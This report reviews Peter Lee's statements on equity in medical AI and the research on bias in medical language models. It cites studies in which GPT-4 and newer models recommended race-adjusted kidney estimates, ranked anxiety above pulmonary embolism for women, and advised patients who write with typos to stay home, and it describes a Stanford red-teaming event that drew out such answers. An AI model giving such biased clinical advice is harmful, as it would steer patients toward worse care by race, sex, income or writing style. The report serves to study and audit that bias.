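# Peter Lee on health equity, bias and access in medical AI

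## Who Peter Lee is and what he has said about equity

Peter Lee is a computer scientist and Microsoft executive who tested GPT-4, an AI system made by OpenAI, on medical tasks before its public release in March 2023. Later that year he published a book with two coauthors on what such systems could do for medicine. He has discussed several times whether AI will narrow or widen the gaps in health between groups of people. He is hopeful because he thinks AI could bring good medical information to people who lack it, but he has also said that these systems carry human biases and that technology alone will not make care fair.

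Lee taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 to 2010 and headed its computer science department. According to Microsoft, he set up a technology office at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, before joining the company in 2010. He ran Microsoft's research laboratories worldwide and then became President, Microsoft Science. He is a member of the National Academy of Medicine but is not a physician. On October 1, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee had announced his departure from Microsoft that week. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* that he plans to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI.

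Lee made all his statements on equity while working at Microsoft, which has money at stake as OpenAI's partner and a seller of AI for health care. According to an older biography, the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*, he oversaw teams that built new lines of business, the largest of them in health care and life sciences. Herrera notes that in 2025 Microsoft announced a tool that it said could diagnose disease four times more accurately than a group of doctors. The company has also developed a health AI with the Mayo Clinic, where Lee is a trustee, according to Euronews' *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop new ‘safe and trusted’ AI for health* (2026).

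### Two routes to unequal care

Health equity is the aim that nobody has worse health or care because of race, sex, income, language or where they live. A health disparity is a measured difference in health or care between groups.

GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. It is trained to predict how a passage continues, and with enough training it can continue a question with a plausible answer. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for medicine. In *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) describe its training data as open material from the internet, such as medical texts, research papers and health system websites, with no private patient records. In their tests, it still correctly answered more than 90 percent of questions from the US medical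 licensing exam.

People's writing also reflects how they have treated one another, and a model trained on it can repeat the pattern. The result is bias, which means that a person or system treats groups of patients systematically differently when their medical needs do not justify it. Access is a separate problem, because a model that gives everyone equally good answers may still widen a disparity if some people cannot pay for it, read what it writes or reach it at all.

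Writers on the subject often treat access and bias as one problem. *A Systematic Review of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models* puts both under the heading of bias. It notes that GPT-4 came with a monthly fee, unlike the older GPT-3.5, and that answers in the style of scientific websites may exclude some readers. It then cites evidence of bias by gender, race and religion in ChatGPT's output. The difference matters for judging Lee's proposals because fixing one problem can worsen the other. A health system that gives every patient a free chatbot removes the fee but also exposes many more people to whatever bias the model has.

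### What Lee said in 2023

Lee's team got GPT-4 at the end of the summer of 2022, he recalled in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's late-2023 interview *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. In his foreword to *The AI Revolution in Medicine* by Lee, Goldberg and Kohane (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes that he and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, let a small number of people try the model early in a few key areas, including medicine. Lee's assignment came from both companies. He held thousands of chat sessions with the model and found strong reasoning mixed with "alarmingly absurd blunders".

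About two weeks after GPT-4's release, Lee and colleagues presented it to doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article's main text doesn't discuss equity. Where the word "bias" appears, they apply it to themselves, as employees of the companies behind GPT-4. They work through three examples: a consultation with a 20-year-old runner who has an eating disorder, an exam question about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs, and a doctor's query about a patient with chronic lung disease. They don't change the patient's race, sex or income in any of the examples to see whether the answer changes.

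They worried about a different kind of error. In the runner's case, GPT-4's medical note included a body-mass index that nobody had mentioned in the consultation. Because of mistakes like this, they left open how far users can trust the output and how much checking it needs. They do mention that GPT-4 works in many languages and can explain insurance notices and lab results to lay readers. Both abilities bear on access, but they do not ask who would benefit. A doctor who relied on the main text would have known to look for invented facts, but would have found no warning about answers that shift with the patient's skin colour.

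The book, which came out in April 2023, gives access much more weight. Lee wrote it with Carey Goldberg, a medical and science journalist, and Isaac "Zak" Kohane, a physician who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics. They wrote while GPT-4 was still secret, and they state that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had editorial control. The three main points of their prologue are that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that its risks call for testing on the widest scale, and that work on the broadest possible access must begin at once. In the first chapter, which Lee wrote, he lists licensing and regulation among the open issues, then calls fair and equitable access "perhaps the biggest question of all".

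Other people make the larger promises in the book. Altman writes of bringing medical knowledge to the billions who lack decent health care, and Bill Gates says in an endorsement at the front that AI can reduce inequity. The fictional scene that opens the book, by contrast, is set in a well-resourced US hospital with an intensive care unit, an affiliated cancer centre and insured patients. GPT-4 helps a young doctor find a treatment and write to an insurer. It also gives the doctor discharge instructions in a patient's native Portuguese, the scene's only sign of a language barrier.

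Lee's chapter includes a small test of readability. He asked GPT-4 to re-explain an exam answer for a layperson with minimal medical knowledge. The new version used shorter sentences and plainer words, but it still contained "acute poststreptococcal glomerulonephritis" and "complement component 3", terms that a lay reader might well have needed help to understand.

His fullest general statement on equity in 2023 came in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement interview. Speaking as a technologist, he said that "our dream" was to put "the world's best and most empowering medical information into everybody's hands equally", and so make access to care more equitable. But he had come to realise that it would not be that easy, and that technology "isn't a silver bullet". The systems show biases, he said, because they reflect humans and are therefore "inherently biased just like we are". He took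 some hope from his impression that GPT-4 could spot bias in others, and he wanted AI to become a tool against unfairness.

The comparison with human bias is fair but leaves out scale, since a prejudiced doctor harms the patients of one practice, while one model may answer questions from a large part of a country's population. Goldberg later cited 50 million medical queries a day to Microsoft's Copilot and Bing. Lee did ask for a human in the loop when GPT-4 proposes a diagnosis, meaning that a clinician checks the output before it affects a patient, but this doesn't help people who have no clinician and consult a chatbot instead.

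In the interview, Lee also illustrated what he meant by empowerment with examples from his own family. He used GPT-4 to understand notices from his employer's health insurance and the blood results from his annual physical. He and his two sisters used it to prepare for a 15-minute call with one of their late father's specialists, when the strain of caring for him from a distance had set them quarrelling. These benefits are believable and probably matter to many families. But in each case the patient already had an insurer, a laboratory or a specialist, so we can learn little from these examples about people who have none of these.

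### The 2025 podcast and the exchange with Umair Shah

Two years after the book came out, Lee returned to it in the Microsoft Research podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*. The series ran from March 20 to August 21, 2025, with an introduction and eleven episodes. His guests included hospital executives, software developers, bioethicists, economists and medical students, and he asked them what he and his coauthors had got right and wrong.

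Lee put the equity question most directly to Umair Shah, a physician who was Washington State's secretary of health from 2020 to January 2025, in the August 7 episode, *Reimagining healthcare delivery and public health with AI* (Lee, Shah and Farrugia). As they discussed the COVID-19 pandemic, Lee recalled the rise of misinformation and the "very, very significant inequities in outcomes". He said one could argue that AI "both exacerbates the problem but also gives you new tools" to mitigate it, and asked for Shah's view.

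Shah agreed, and called it "two sides of one coin". He argued that if the literature or the media already contain skewed information about a population, AI will tend to accumulate it, and users will take the result for the best available knowledge without seeing what is missing. He thought AI could also deepen inequalities in whom people trust for information, or remove them. To address these problems, he wanted public health officials to help build the tools. He objected to governments that forbid their staff even to try AI, because that leaves the design to technology companies with no advice from the field.

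Neither Lee nor Shah offered a measurement. Lee named no case in which AI had made outcomes more or less equal, and Shah's account of the harm is plausible but describes only what could happen. "Both ways" is hard to dispute as a forecast, but it is also hard to use without knowing which effect will be larger, and for whom.

Shah's claims about who gets the tools were better supported. He cited a survey in which two-thirds to three-quarters of local health agencies rated their AI capacity as low or lower than ideal. He also said that delivering care takes 95 or 96 cents of every health dollar, and that technology companies go where the money is. During the pandemic, some agencies still received case reports by fax, with the same patient's name spelled several ways and birth dates missing. An agency with records like these has little usable data to give an AI system, however good the system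 is. This is also a problem of access, but it is the agency that goes without, and the people who depend on it may never learn what they missed.

Lee accepted much of this. When Shah said that companies gravitate towards the delivery of care, Lee answered that "techies", himself included, gravitate even more narrowly to diagnosis. He also said that using AI to draw insights from population data, which the book had predicted, had proved harder and slower than expected. After the interview, he admitted to listeners that he had been slow to see how broad and important public health is, and he called the field arguably underfunded and underappreciated.

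### The end of the series, and 2026

In the finale, which Microsoft Research released two weeks later, Lee widened the criticism. He said the book had been "fairly focused or maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he personally had never stepped back to think about the whole health system. That bears on equity because many disparities begin outside the consulting room. Kohane added that when he looked for medicine's contribution to the growth of human lifespans over two centuries, he found one small bump from vaccines and another from antibiotics, and credited the rest to nutrition and sanitation. Goldberg disagreed about what follows for AI, and Lee did not settle the matter. She said most ways of improving public health come down to getting people to smoke less, eat better, sleep and exercise, and that AI cannot help much with those but can help with diagnosis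 and treatment.

Goldberg also observed that the half of humanity without decent access to care still did not seem to be using AI much, although the book had presented this as one of the brightest prospects. Lee again replied, "I see it both ways." He said medicine was taking AI seriously and moving fast, but he could not help feeling that there should be more to see by now.

Kohane made the episode's most concrete argument about unequal care. He said that patients at a cancer centre get therapies targeted at their tumour's mutations if they qualify, while patients elsewhere do not because nobody there thinks of the drugs. An AI system, he argued, could suggest them. As evidence, he described the case of his friend and former student Atul Butte, a medical researcher who has since died. Kohane entered Butte's diagnosis and mutations into GPT-4, which replied that the mutations did not fit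 the diagnosis, and the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. The case is a striking example of what the technology can do, but it is awkward for an argument about equity because Butte was a professor at a leading medical school, his wife was a biologist, and his friend had access to a model that the public did not yet know about.

At the end, each of the three named a hope for the next two years. Kohane wanted AI agents that act only for the patient, and said he would leave the trade-offs over limited money to politicians and public health officials. Goldberg agreed with him. Lee hoped that the digital records that burden doctors and nurses would finally "amount to something meaningful in the care of patients". None of them said who would benefit first.

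Lee has kept giving interviews since then. In March 2026 he discussed the history of neural networks, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the administrative layers of health care in Lifers with Christina Farr's *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (2026). In October he told Herrera that in both medicine and Formula 1, well-trained teams must make rapid, consequential decisions with too little information. He did not discuss equity in that interview. His latest known position on equity dates from August 2025.

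## Bias in the models' medical answers

Lee said in 2023 that AI systems are biased because people are. Researchers have since tested models for bias by asking them medical questions and checking whether a patient's race, sex or income changes the answers. Early tests of GPT-4 showed a good deal of bias. Several newer models answer questions about pain the same way for Black and white patients, but tests of other medical decisions still show differences, some of them large.

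### How bias reaches an answer

Bias begins in the training data. Medical records show how doctors treated people, which isn't always how they should have treated them. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency patients in which 45 percent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men with similar pain scores. Old textbooks and web pages also contain ideas that doctors have since rejected.

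Some groups barely appear in the material. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist who studies bias in medical AI, described this to Lee in the episode *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health* (Lee, Ravitsky and colleagues) of his podcast in May 2025. During her doctorate in genetics, she had realised that most large studies covered people of European ancestry, which left out both her and Lee.

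Training then carries these patterns into the model without checking whether a source is sound or out of date. Many developers also have people grade the model's answers, then train it further to favour the kind that got high grades. This can remove a prejudice only if the graders notice it.

Finally, the prompt can bring out what the model has learned. The prompt may state a patient's race or sex outright, or imply it through a name, a pronoun or a style of writing. Changing these details may change the most likely continuation even when the clinical facts stay the same, because the model is continuing a text about a different kind of person.

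The effect of the data is easiest to see in software that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, because researchers have changed the data for these programs and measured the results. The programs are image classifiers, not language models, but they also learn from examples. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, all with a biopsy result. They matched images of dark skin to images of light skin by diagnosis and the patient's age and sex, then ran three existing programs on them.

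All three models were worse at telling cancers from harmless lesions on dark skin than on light skin. DeepDerm caught 69 percent of the 49 cancers on light skin (about 34) and 23 percent of the 48 on dark skin (about 11).

The researchers then trained two of the programs further on the new images, and the gap closed. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, DeepDerm had scored 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark. After the extra training it scored 0.72 and 0.74. The researchers had also tried training methods designed to make algorithms fairer, without adding new images, but these did not narrow the gap. This is good evidence that the main problem was the data.

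More photographs won't always be enough, though, because somebody has to label them. Three dermatologists who judged the same images by eye also missed more cancers on dark skin, catching 59 percent of them, compared with 72 percent on light skin. Developers often use judgments like these as the correct answers in training, so a program can learn the doctors' mistakes. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a later meta-analysis, still found a gap of 0.07 on the same scale.

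### Two early tests of GPT-4

Soon after GPT-4 came out, Daneshjou's group began testing language models for race-based medicine, which means using a patient's race as if it were a biological fact when diagnosing, measuring or treating. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* by Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), four physicians wrote nine questions, some about formulas that once included race and some about false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. The group asked GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer.

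All four models gave some answers that repeated debunked ideas about race, and all four described a difference in skin thickness between Black and white people that does not exist. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10 to 15 percent lower in Black people than in white people of the same age and size. But all five of its answers on pain threshold correctly said that it is the same in Black and white patients, and every model rejected the idea that white people have larger brains. The researchers suggest that human graders may have corrected the models on the most notorious topics, but they could not check this because the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

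The kidney answers show how such an error could hurt someone. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear. A lower estimate means worse function. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which US laboratories used widely, multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 for Black patients. The usual justification was that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine.

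If the equation gives a white patient an estimate of 18, it multiplies that by 1.16 for a Black patient with the same blood result, age and sex, giving about 21. Under the rules of the US transplant network, adults can start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the white patient can start. A new equation without race has replaced the old one, a change the National Kidney Foundation announced in 2021 in *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function*.

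Two years later, GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 still produced instructions in some runs to include race in the kidney calculation, and some answers included the claim about muscle as justification. Daneshjou told Lee this was one of the most egregious responses in the study. The kidney error also appeared when the question didn't mention race, whereas the models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question specified a Black patient. Leaving race out of the prompt would therefore have prevented only the lung error.

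The study showed that these errors occur, but not how often a doctor would encounter one. The physicians chose questions likely to expose bad answers, and they counted even one bad answer out of five as a failure.

The second early test was closer to ordinary clinical work. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, ran GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure platform. They first asked it to invent patients with particular diseases, as a teacher might for a class, and compared the results with true US prevalence. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Study Assesses GPT-4's Potential to Perpetuate Racial, Gender Biases* (2023), they ran each of ten prompts 100 times, and GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups for 89 percent of the diseases. When they asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more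 common in Black people and in women, GPT-4 described a Black woman 81 percent of the time.

They also ran swap tests, giving GPT-4 the same case several times and changing only a detail such as the patient's race or sex. In 37 percent of the 19 cases they took from a training tool for doctors, the change significantly affected how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In a case of pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic or anxiety higher for women than for men. In other cases, taken from research on implicit bias, it was more likely to rate Black men as abusing the opioid Percocet than women of any group tested.

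These results were a stronger warning than those from the race-based questions, because a doctor would have no reason to doubt any single answer. It is reasonable to consider anxiety in a breathless patient. The bias shows up only when someone compares the answers for women with those for men, and a doctor sees one patient at a time. Emily Alsentzer, the paper's corresponding author, made the same point about tools that rely on a clinician to verify the output. This is a serious weakness in Lee's proposal for a human in the loop, at least as a protection against bias.

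Another early study, *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for white patients, which mirrors real disparities in care. These projections might accurately forecast what hospitals will do, but a hospital that used them to decide who needs more care would repeat the disparity.

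### Tests of newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these findings are dated. In a much larger test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). They collected more than 1.7 million answers about how urgent each case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental health assessment.

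The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often recommended no further tests for those with low incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, according to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

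Some of these differences are better evidence of bias than others. A doctor may reasonably consider homelessness when deciding whether to admit someone, because the patient has nowhere to recover, but income has no bearing on whether an injury needs a scan. The extra care for some groups is the reverse of the familiar complaint that doctors do too little for them, though a needless procedure or psychiatric referral can also do harm. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* notes that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

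The biases also varied a lot in size. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, the significant shifts in urgency for individual models were only about 3 percent. But GPT-4o was 73 percent more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless.

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the same test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for several LGBTQIA+ groups in every case, while GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 percent of cases for comparable groups.

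Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave twelve models 100 invented cases of dizziness. The models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients, and brain scans slightly more often for patients with low incomes. Both effects are the opposite of the 2025 results. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the medical problem, so a hospital can't simply correct for bias in one known direction. The gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that the models rely more on social labels when the diagnostic information is less clear.

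Models can also show bias when the prompt doesn't name the patient's demographic group. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages but kept the clinical facts. They added typos and extra spaces to imitate people with limited English or little experience with computers, as well as hesitant or dramatic language. As MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports, the four models became 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage at home. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for women, even after the researchers removed every explicit sign of gender. In follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

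Writing style may matter more than demographic labels for people who use a chatbot without a doctor, because few of them will state their race and income, but their writing style will show in what they type. The error is dangerous because it keeps sick people at home.

### Less bias in questions about pain

The best evidence of improvement comes from Young and Matthews, who tested 17 models in November 2026. They gave the models short cases of patients in pain. The patients were of four races and two sexes, and each case either stated the patient's identity or implied it with a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared each answer with the one for a white man with the same condition.

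None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. A few differences stood out when the researchers looked at each model separately, and all of them favoured Black patients. The 50 cases come from Q-Pain, a set of questions public since 2021. Its creators had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, so newer models seem to lack a bias that older ones showed on the same material.

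Young and Matthews also explain that some reports of bias may be exaggerated because models often change their answers when asked the same question twice. In work they cite, six models changed their decisions between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of the time with the same prompt. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that adding a patient's race and sex to exam questions changed 20.3 percent of the answers, but some of those changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. Their method also added an age of 45 to questions that didn't open with an age, so a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old.

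Even the choice of a name can create a false result. One model in the pain study seemed to rate every minority patient's pain higher than a white man's, but the researchers noticed that the gap came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ordinary ratings.

The good result has limits. The models had to answer in a fixed format with a one-sentence explanation, which is much tidier than a real medical record or conversation. The proprietary models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or older. The opioid results are less certain than the pain ratings. The first part of the study used only six cases, and its data could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

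The choice of model made a far larger difference. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of answers and another in 93 percent. The model a hospital buys may therefore affect a patient more than how that model handles race.

I think the pain study and the *Nature Medicine* study can both be right, since they tested different things.

Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while many of the largest effects in the earlier study came from income, housing and sexuality. They cite an audit of emergency triage that found a similar pattern. Race, language and insurance status caused no harmful changes in priority, but homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use did. Developers may have taken particular care over race when training their models, though Young and Matthews did not test this.

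Models still show sex bias in other tasks. In an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of the answers, depending on the model. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also found stable sex biases that differed from model to model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Alibaba's Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. This bias did not appear in the Qwen models Young and Matthews tested.

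### What Lee conceded in 2025

Most of this research doesn't address Lee, but Daneshjou discussed her work with him in the May 2025 episode. Lee called her 2022 skin study "must reading" and said that because of her work on language models, bias had overtaken hallucination, the invention of false facts, as the most central and difficult issue. He added, "I think we underestimated the magnitude of the issue in our book."

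Lee said the book covered "a little bit, not too much, about noticing biases". It also reported that GPT-4 could often spot bias in decisions the authors showed it. After the interview, Lee told listeners that he, Goldberg and Kohane had recognised the problem and written about it, but that he doubted any of them had "really understood the full implications".

This admission is frank, and timing partly explains it. The book came out in April 2023, before either of the early studies of GPT-4. But Q-Pain had already found bias in GPT-3, and the skin study had come out eight months earlier. Lee had also been testing GPT-4 for months. A simple swap test only requires changing a word or two in the prompt, so he and his coauthors could have run some themselves.

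Daneshjou uses a model herself for letters to insurers, and she did not conclude that doctors should stop using the models. She told Lee that the health system is broken and that patients struggle to get care. She thinks the best uses for now are those where people can easily verify the facts. Such checks can catch an invented dose or a false statement in a letter, but they won't reveal a bias that appears only across many patients.

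Lee also credited her with the insight that AI "might always be guilty of the same biases" as people and health care organisations. Later evidence doesn't quite fit this. The models that Young and Matthews tested did not repeat a well-documented human bias about pain. Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos made models' answers worse but did not affect clinicians in the same way. A hospital that checks a model only for the biases it knows from its own staff could fail to notice that the model gives worse advice to patients who make a few spelling mistakes.

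## Using AI to detect and correct bias

Lee's most distinctive idea about equity is that a biased model can still help people find and reduce bias. Later tests partly support this. Language models can identify many biased answers, but in a test by Daneshjou's group, the best model usually missed a large share and raised about three false alarms for each bias it caught. Lee's recommended safeguard, a doctor who checks the AI, can make diagnosis more accurate for everyone and still widen the gap between groups.

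### How a biased model could spot bias

In the 2023 interview with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Lee said that GPT-4 "has biases just like human beings" but is "amazingly good at spotting biases" in things it reads and in decisions by people or other AI systems. He gave the example of a scenario about informed consent that included a biased decision, and said GPT-4 "very reliably" noticed such biases. He made a more modest claim in 2025, when he told Daneshjou that the model had spotted a possible bias "more often than not" while he and his coauthors were writing the book.

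A biased model can still spot bias because making a decision and checking one for bias are different tasks. When a model proposes a diagnosis, the patient's race or sex can influence the answer. Asking whether a decision was biased directs the model to race and sex, and its training data probably includes plenty of writing about prejudice in medicine. For example, the same model might use race in a formula for kidney function in one conversation and explain in another why doctors stopped doing so.

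Lee had also noticed that GPT-4 was in some ways better at criticising work than producing it. He suggested doctors could write their own list of possible diagnoses, then ask the model to critique it.

But a critic can only find bias that is visible in the text. It would miss bias that shows up only when the same case is run again with a detail such as the patient's sex changed. For example, GPT-4 ranked anxiety higher as a possible diagnosis for a breathless woman than for a breathless man.

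Lee's example also contained a bias from the start, so it could show whether GPT-4 recognises bias, but not how often it reports bias in fair decisions. His claim would fail if the critic missed many biases, raised so many false alarms that people stopped reading them, or shared the blind spots of the model it was checking.

### Daneshjou's tests

In the May 2025 episode by Lee and colleagues, Daneshjou told Lee that "a little back and forth on Twitter" between them had inspired her group to study his claim. She described a preprint in which other language models check a model's answer for bias and write critiques that the model can use to improve it.

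*Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, by Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, is the published paper that best fits her description, though it may not be the same work. It appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference and covers only the first half of the process. A model critiques an answer, then uses the critique to reconsider its own verdict on whether the answer is biased. No model rewrites the answer, so the paper can't show whether critiques make answers fairer.

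*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming event at Stanford, where 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals deliberately looked for failures in ChatGPT by writing realistic medical requests. The researchers ran 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT and judged 303 of the 1,504 answers inappropriate, including 101 that showed bias. Lee told listeners that Daneshjou's advice on red teaming had proved "important in practice".

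A biased answer can look harmless on its own. In one example, participants asked for a history of a patient's current illness, and the model invented details about the patient's private life. It gave a white patient a supportive husband, two children, a teaching job and a love of gardening. It described a Black patient as a divorced man who lived alone, had strained relationships with his family and loved basketball. Either history could be true of a real person, and a reviewer noticed the stereotype by comparing them.

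Newer versions sometimes did worse. GPT-4 gave 20 biased answers, and the later GPT-4o gave 29. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately but a newer version did not. A hospital that tests a model once and then accepts its supplier's updates could therefore end up with problems that the tested version did not have.

Ansari and colleagues used a slightly different count of the same data, in which human reviewers had marked 20 of GPT-4's answers as biased and 362 as unbiased. They asked four models to judge the answers, using five styles of prompt. When GPT-4o wrote a critique before judging, it caught 58 percent of the biased answers and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the unbiased ones, averaged over the five styles.

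Because biased answers were rare, only about a quarter of the answers GPT-4o flagged at these rates would be biased. It would catch about 12 of the 20 biased answers and also flag about 38 of the 362 unbiased ones. Someone who read only the flagged answers would never see the eight biased ones it missed. GPT-4o would be useful as a first screen, since a person would have 50 answers to read instead of 382, but it would fall well short of detecting bias "very reliably".

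Prompting worked far better when it told the model to "walk me through this context in manageable parts", summarising and analysing as it went. With this instruction, GPT-4o caught every biased answer, and 87 percent of the answers it flagged were biased. With the similar and more familiar instruction to think "step by step", it caught only 65 percent of the biased answers.

If that result holds up, it largely vindicates Lee. But the effect is surprisingly large for one sentence, and the dataset contains only 72 biased answers, all from versions of ChatGPT. Another team should repeat the test on new answers before a hospital relies on it.

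The study offers less evidence on whether a critic model has the same blind spots as the model it checks. GPT-4o and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI. Meta's Llama 3.3 caught fewer of GPT-4's biased answers (45 percent), but it may simply be worse at the task. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on biased text may reinforce the same biases when used to audit.

The human verdicts that serve as the correct answers can also miss bias. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes how people rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, to the questions about race-based medicine that Daneshjou's group wrote. The model repeated the false belief about skin thickness, but only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also reported no bias when the model recommended kidney calculators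 that adjust for race.

If the Stanford reviewers missed biases in the same way, some of GPT-4o's 38 false alarms may have been real biases. If there were also biases that neither the reviewers nor the model noticed, GPT-4o's score would be too high.

### Finding bias in doctors' notes

Lee's claim covered human decisions as well as AI answers. Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this use in *Using large language models to promote health equity*. They don't mention Lee, but they also argue that a biased model can still be useful for detecting bias.

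Their main example is the language in medical records. Doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than white patients. Researchers have often searched for such language by keyword, which can miss a note that politely casts doubt on a patient's honesty. A language model can take the surrounding sentences into account. It could also speed up the search for bias in medical textbooks, which now takes experts a lot of time.

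A hospital could run a model over thousands of notes and compare the results for Black and white patients. This might expose a pattern that no single note would show and that a critic reading a single answer would miss. But if the model judged one group's notes more leniently, it would distort the comparison, so someone would still have to check a sample by hand.

Pierson and colleagues also propose using models to turn free text into tables. Health researchers read clinical notes one by one to find out whether patients have jobs, housing or insurance, and clinicians read trial reports the same way to see who took part. If a model did this work, researchers could measure disparities that are too expensive to measure today. This may be the more dependable use, because checking whether a note mentions insurance is easier than checking whether its tone is unfair.

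Their paper argues for a line of research and contains no new test of how well models detect bias, but it does show how little attention the idea had received. In a random sample of 100 papers on language models that used words such as "bias" or "fairness", most of the annotators agreed that 33 were actually about equity. Of those, 28 dealt with harms and only five looked for ways to promote equity.

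### Correcting the answers

The evidence that AI can correct bias in its own answers is weaker than the evidence that it can detect bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, found that debiasing algorithms and changes to prompts "showed promise", but concluded that developers still need validated methods before clinics use the models.

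One approach is to generate several answers and compare them. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes a system that looks up medical sources and answers the question from different demographic perspectives, to check that the science stays the same. It then takes a majority vote, which improved both accuracy and fairness. This is close to a built-in swap test, so it can catch differences that a critic reading one answer would miss. But a vote can't remove an error that most of the answers share, such as recommending an outdated kidney formula.

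In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) built the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 into a workflow that retrieves outside information before making a diagnosis. The workflow showed less explicit racial bias than the model alone on some measures, but not all. The average p-value improved by 0.03 and the median by 0.12. A p-value shows how easily chance could explain a difference between groups but doesn't directly show how large the difference is, so these figures are weak evidence that patients of different races would get noticeably more equal diagnoses.

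### Kohane's case for optimism

In another podcast episode, published by Microsoft Research in May 2025, Lee told his coauthors that he felt "we underplayed" bias in the book. Kohane pushed back. He said he knows that 100,000 practising doctors have biases, but he has "no way of actually measuring that", and even if he could, changing them would be practically impossible. He said he can measure an AI system's bias "at scale and affordably", and can change it somewhat, perhaps in some cases completely. Goldberg agreed.

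Lee answered with Daneshjou's point that there is bias in the whole system as well as in individuals, and Kohane accepted it. Structural bias limits Kohane's argument, because a model could give two patients the same advice to see a specialist when only one of them can get an appointment, and no correction to the model would change that.

Kohane is right that models are much easier to test than doctors. No group of doctors could have given the 1.7 million answers behind the *Nature Medicine* study that UCSF summarised. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, published in July 2026, also includes 415 ready-made bias tests. Three clinicians wrote 111 of them, trying to provoke bias while keeping the cases realistic.

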